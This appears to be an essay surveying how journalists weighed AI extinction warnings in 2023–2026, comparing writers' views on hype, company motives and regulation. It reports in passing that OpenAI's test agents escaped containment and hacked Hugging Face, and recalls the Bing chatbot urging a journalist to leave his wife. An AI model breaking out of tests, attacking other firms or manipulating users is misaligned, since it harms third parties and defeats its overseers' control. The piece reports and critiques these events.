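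The division between extinction risk and present harms was never very clear. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued, before ChatGPT existed, that the social and political harms of ordinary AI could make other threats to humanity worse. On that view, even someone who cared only about extinction would have reason to care about the problems ethicists raise.

The incidents also pose a problem for the self-interest argument, because they attracted the attention of regulators, and by November AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. A cynic could still say that there is no better advertisement than a model that can hack a company by itself. The disclosures also don't prove that the companies are candid, since OpenAI spoke up only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

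The ethicists' claim about responsibility has held up better than their contrast between real and imagined dangers. Words like "escape" make it easy to forget that people at OpenAI and Anthropic chose to run these tests and were supposed to contain them. The European Commission has been questioning both companies about the breaches since October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. However, the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If it doesn't, the EU could not fine a company whose model breaks into another firm during testing, although it could fine a company for failing to tell users they are talking to a chatbot.

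## How do other technology journalists treat the same warnings?

Only a blurb shows what Coldewey said about doomerism in June 2023, but Parmy Olson set out a similar argument in full that month in *Comment: We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* (2023). She made both the self-interest argument and the distraction argument. She thought extinction talk was drawing attention away from measures such as a European rule that would force OpenAI to disclose the copyrighted material behind ChatGPT.

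Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, gave an example of danger as a selling point. More than a decade earlier, DeepMind's founders had spoken openly about AI's existential threat when they asked venture capitalists such as Peter Thiel for money. They got the money, though the threat may not have been the reason. She also noted that Google had fired Gebru and Mitchell, and that Microsoft and Twitter had broken up their AI ethics teams. Those cuts began well before the extinction statement, so they are better evidence that companies dislike criticism than that fear of extinction pushed the critics out.

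Olson had "no issue" with scientists who wanted to align AI with human values, and thought that her remedy, transparency, would help them too, since it's hard to control a system that nobody can inspect. Coldewey also wanted transparency, but under his rule people would know that a machine had produced the text in front of them, while Olson wanted outsiders to examine how the machine worked, so a company could easily obey one of these rules and break the other.

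By September 2026 Olson was complaining that a warning didn't go far enough. Amodei had responded to Coxon's resignation with an essay proposing that laboratories slow their most advanced research and let outside auditors work inside the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, replied that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's work on AI agents that can create their own successors. She cited as a precedent the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974.

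She still thinks Amodei tends to exaggerate, but her argument has changed. In 2023 she asked why anyone who saw even a tiny chance of wiping out civilisation would build the technology, and she used the question to cast doubt on the executives. After AI agents escaped and hacked other companies, she used much the same question to argue for stopping the executives.

### Critics who still call it a sales pitch

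Karl Bode stayed much closer to the scepticism of 2023. His *Selling You The End Of The World* (2026) advises readers to replace "AI" with "software automation" in any headline and see if it still works. He thinks doomsday warnings come partly from executives, who want to oversell their products and write their own rules, and partly from engineers "spooked by their own algorithmic card tricks". So he allows that some of those giving the warnings are sincere, which the blurb for Coldewey's episode does not.

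Bode also doubts the systems' abilities more than Coldewey did. Coldewey called them "sophisticated", whereas Bode says companies want people to believe that automation is far more capable than it is. He published this in June 2026, and it became much harder to defend after the mathematical results of that autumn. His view of responsibility has held up better. About a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, he wrote that if software escapes control and does damage, the people who designed it are to blame and should be prosecuted. He has little hope of good regulation, though, because he thinks American politics is too corrupt to produce it.

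The sales-pitch argument was still common after Coxon's resignation. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), presents extinction as a fantasy that attracts investment and distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, argues that billionaires are campaigning to profit from panic, and points to reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else. Karen Hao focuses on the companies' power and labour practices, so her criticism is closer to that of the ethicists Coldewey reported on than to his own complaint about impersonation.

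But a sales motive doesn't explain all of these warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He had given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk, before Anthropic had a chatbot to sell.

### Journalists who give the warnings more weight

Casey Newton writes the technology newsletter Platformer. In his 2024 article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he sympathised with insiders who warn of problems that haven't happened yet, but admitted that the safety argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious". By April 2026 he had concluded that executives were being honest when they said AI would bring new risks. He cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find unknown vulnerabilities in decades-old software.

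That column, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, is also relevant to the self-interest argument. Newton quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman can't have written that to sell ChatGPT, which came out seven years later. Olson's story about DeepMind weakens the point a little, because a founder can use the danger to attract investors long before there is a product.

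Newton believed the executives about the risk but didn't trust them. He complained that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, pressed the EU to weaken its AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill to shield it from some liability for serious harm. He grants in Newton (2026), *The AI safety vibe shift*, that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture. He still thinks their warnings deserve to be taken seriously, and the subtitle of Newton (2026), *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the companies "lousy messengers" whom it would be foolish to ignore. Coldewey seems to have shared Newton's distrust but not his conclusion. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which readers may want to bear in mind, especially since OpenAI, whose lobbying he criticizes, is Anthropic's main rival.

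Newton's long-time podcast partner is Kevin Roose, formerly of the *New York Times*. *Kevin Roose*, a page on the prediction-tracking website AGIRecord, quotes a 2025 column in which Roose expected some company to claim by 2026 or 2027 that it had achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with general human-level abilities. He wanted people to start preparing even if it took another decade. In autumn 2026 the two launched a podcast with the public broadcaster NPR (2026) about what they call "AI realism". According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they promise to take AI lab employees' warnings of catastrophe seriously. But they say they have "always resisted being doomer journalists", because coverage that offers only panic can leave people hopeless.

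Kelsey Piper gives the most careful argument of the group. In autumn 2025 she reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Argument, under the title *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. She accepts that a machine far better at planning than any human could destroy humanity. She is a parent, and compares plans for containing such a machine to small children's attempts to fool adults, which fail because the children don't know what gives them away.

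Piper is less convinced by two assumptions that she thinks the book barely defends. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly but has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. If either assumption is wrong, there may be a safer way to build the technology, or time to find out how dangerous it is. Piper guessed that current projects would produce AI that was superhuman in some respects but far from generally superintelligent.

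Even so, she doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence, and she insists that the companies are "not bluffing". She writes that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, people wouldn't spend much time saying it was probably overselling its weapons. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks exposing hype settles the matter, but the comparison assumes some of what is in dispute, since everyone knows that nuclear weapons work.

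### How journalists weighed one warning

Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026 gave journalists a single warning to judge. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people panicked online as millions learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Newton had heard such warnings so often that the post initially made little impression on him.

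Fortune published at least two pieces on 10 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others had not. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggested that the Hugging Face attack had given people a tangible example of AI going wrong when they were already worried about jobs and data centres. Her piece was commentary, so the view is hers and not the magazine's.

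Forlini complained that Coxon was vague. He named no project to shut down, shared no emails or screenshots, and proposed no law. She quoted two journalists who agreed: Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he was not blowing the whistle on either company. But she gave him credit for giving up his Anthropic shares, which meant he couldn't profit from its stock market debut, and for making it easier for others to speak.

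Coxon alleged that OpenAI and Anthropic were acting irresponsibly, and it is right to ask for documents when someone alleges misconduct. Documents would help much less with his forecast, because they can't show that a future machine will kill everyone. He also made a claim about what the people building AI believe, which Hubinger publicly confirmed, at least for himself and his colleagues.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for general readers, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to and enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He thinks the problem is the belief that humanity's fate depends on winning a race to build it, because people who believe this care less about the damage they do along the way. He thinks this is why OpenAI gave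 its agents dangerous features and removed restrictions in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants someone to intervene.

Newport allows that self-interest, such as OpenAI's hopes of a stock market listing, may have played a part, but says his sources have persuaded him that sincere futurism drives much of the recklessness. His confidence about what the companies can't build is less convincing. A reader replied that the leading models had gone from at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it completely within the year. A test score doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but Newport offers little reason to think the missing innovations are as far away as he says.

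The table compares the main writers with Coldewey. A blank means that the pieces discussed here don't give a clear answer.

| Writer | Are AI's abilities overstated? | Is extinction plausible? | What moves the companies? | What should be regulated or stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldewey, 2023 | Yes | Fears "overblown", in his producers' word | Probably self-interest | Software that impersonates people |
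| Olson, 2023 | | A vague, distant prospect | Marketing and avoiding scrutiny | Secrecy about how AI works |
| Olson, 2026 | | Danger serious enough to halt some research | Naivety or hubris | Work on self-improving AI |
| Bode, 2026 | Yes | Not in the film version | Sales and favourable rules | Harm to workers, consumers and privacy |
| Newport, 2026 | Yes, as a route to superintelligence | Not from current methods | Mostly sincere futurism | Reckless experiments |
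| Newton, 2026 | No | Worth taking seriously | Mixed motives | AI companies, by democratic means |
| Roose, 2025–26 | No | Worth taking seriously | | |
| Piper, in The Argument, 2025 | No | Yes, if anyone builds superintelligence | Often sincere belief | Building superintelligence |

Few of these journalists trust the companies, whatever they think about extinction. Piper and Newport also agree more than their titles suggest, since before the progress of 2026 Piper too would have bet against the laboratories reaching general superintelligence.

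### TechCrunch after 2023

TechCrunch has continued to discuss both hype and danger on its main podcast, *Equity*, for which one podcast directory lists Coldewey among the credited authors. In October 2025 three of its journalists discussed why it was "not cool to be cautious" about AI. According to the description of the episode, *From SB 243 to ChatGPT*, OpenAI was removing guardrails and venture capitalists were criticising Anthropic for supporting safety regulation. In 2023 the producers of Coldewey's episode had wondered whether the fear was staged for gain, but if investors were punishing caution two years later, staging fear can't have been a very reliable way to please them.

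*Equity* also continued to cover hype. A May 2026 episode discussed the view of Aaron Levie, founder of the software company Box, that the people who decide AI can replace a job are the least likely to understand it. Levie calls this "AI psychosis", a phrase TechCrunch used in the episode's title.

In September 2026 Rebecca Bellan interviewed Connor Leahy for the TechCrunch podcast episode *Superintelligence is coming. Should we let it?*. Leahy is the US director of the campaign group ControlAI, and a profile accompanying his appearance on the Modern CTO Podcast presents a complete ban on superintelligence as possibly the safest path. Interviewing a campaigner doesn't imply agreement, so the episode doesn't show that TechCrunch has changed its position, or that it ever had a single one. But the episode's description treats the Hugging Face breach as a sign of the dangers of systems more capable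 than humans, which is very different from the tone of June 2023.

### Does criticism of the press apply to Coldewey?

In *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine* (2024), Micah Loewinger of the public radio programme *On the Media* accused technology reporters of spreading AI hype. He took his framework from Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter who had studied how the press covered companies such as Uber. Harnett found that reporters wrote first-person reviews of new services and treated founders as heroes in interviews. He argued that even a critical review gives a company free advertising by presenting its product as totally new.

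Loewinger gave good examples of reporters believing too much. They repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but OpenAI had compared it with a group that included many people who had failed before. An MIT researcher put it at the 48th percentile when compared with a more usual group. Journalists also wrote up Devin, an "AI software engineer", from its maker's videos. A programmer who repeated one of the tasks took 36 minutes, but the timestamps showed that Devin had taken more than six hours.

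Julia Angwin, a journalist interviewed for the programme, concluded that reporters should assess the present and recent past rather than the future. Her critics said the software would improve, and it improved enormously. That doesn't excuse reporters who misdescribed it in 2024, but a reader who relied only on accurate accounts of its failures would have been badly prepared for 2026.

The programme also criticised Roose's famous account of his February 2023 conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and urged him to leave his wife. Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry, said the article misled people by attributing intentions and feelings to the chatbot. *What was Hard Fork?* (Newton, 2026) credits the same conversation with bringing AI safety into the mainstream. Both could be right, since it was news that a large company had released a chatbot that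 behaved like this, and a journalist could report it without suggesting that the chatbot meant what it said.

Coldewey clearly agrees with Marx here, since his ban on pseudanthropy would forbid the performance that made Sydney so striking. The rest of the criticism only partly fits him. The favourable headline on his AlphaFold story and his piece on the Rabbit r1 both gave companies attention, and on Harnett's strict view even calling a product "half-baked" is publicity. But nothing in his listed work resembles the fawning founder interview that Harnett describes.

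A different complaint is that sceptical reporters give too little coverage to the largest danger. *Q&A: John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2023), published a week after the extinction statement, suggested that journalists might have to get used to covering AI in existential terms, simply because experts were debating the risk. Mecklin, who edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more cautious, saying the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's downsides seriously and start managing them.

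TechCrunch met CJR's modest standard by reporting the extinction statement and giving Coldewey time to criticise it. Mecklin had set a stricter standard the year before, when he told a climate-journalism group that existential issues must come first because no other issue would matter if civilisation ended. By that standard, if AI really was an existential threat, a reporter who spent the end of 2023 on chatbots posing as people had his priorities wrong. Mecklin did not say that AI was such a threat, and he told CJR that scientists and policy experts disagreed about whether machine superintelligence would ever exist.
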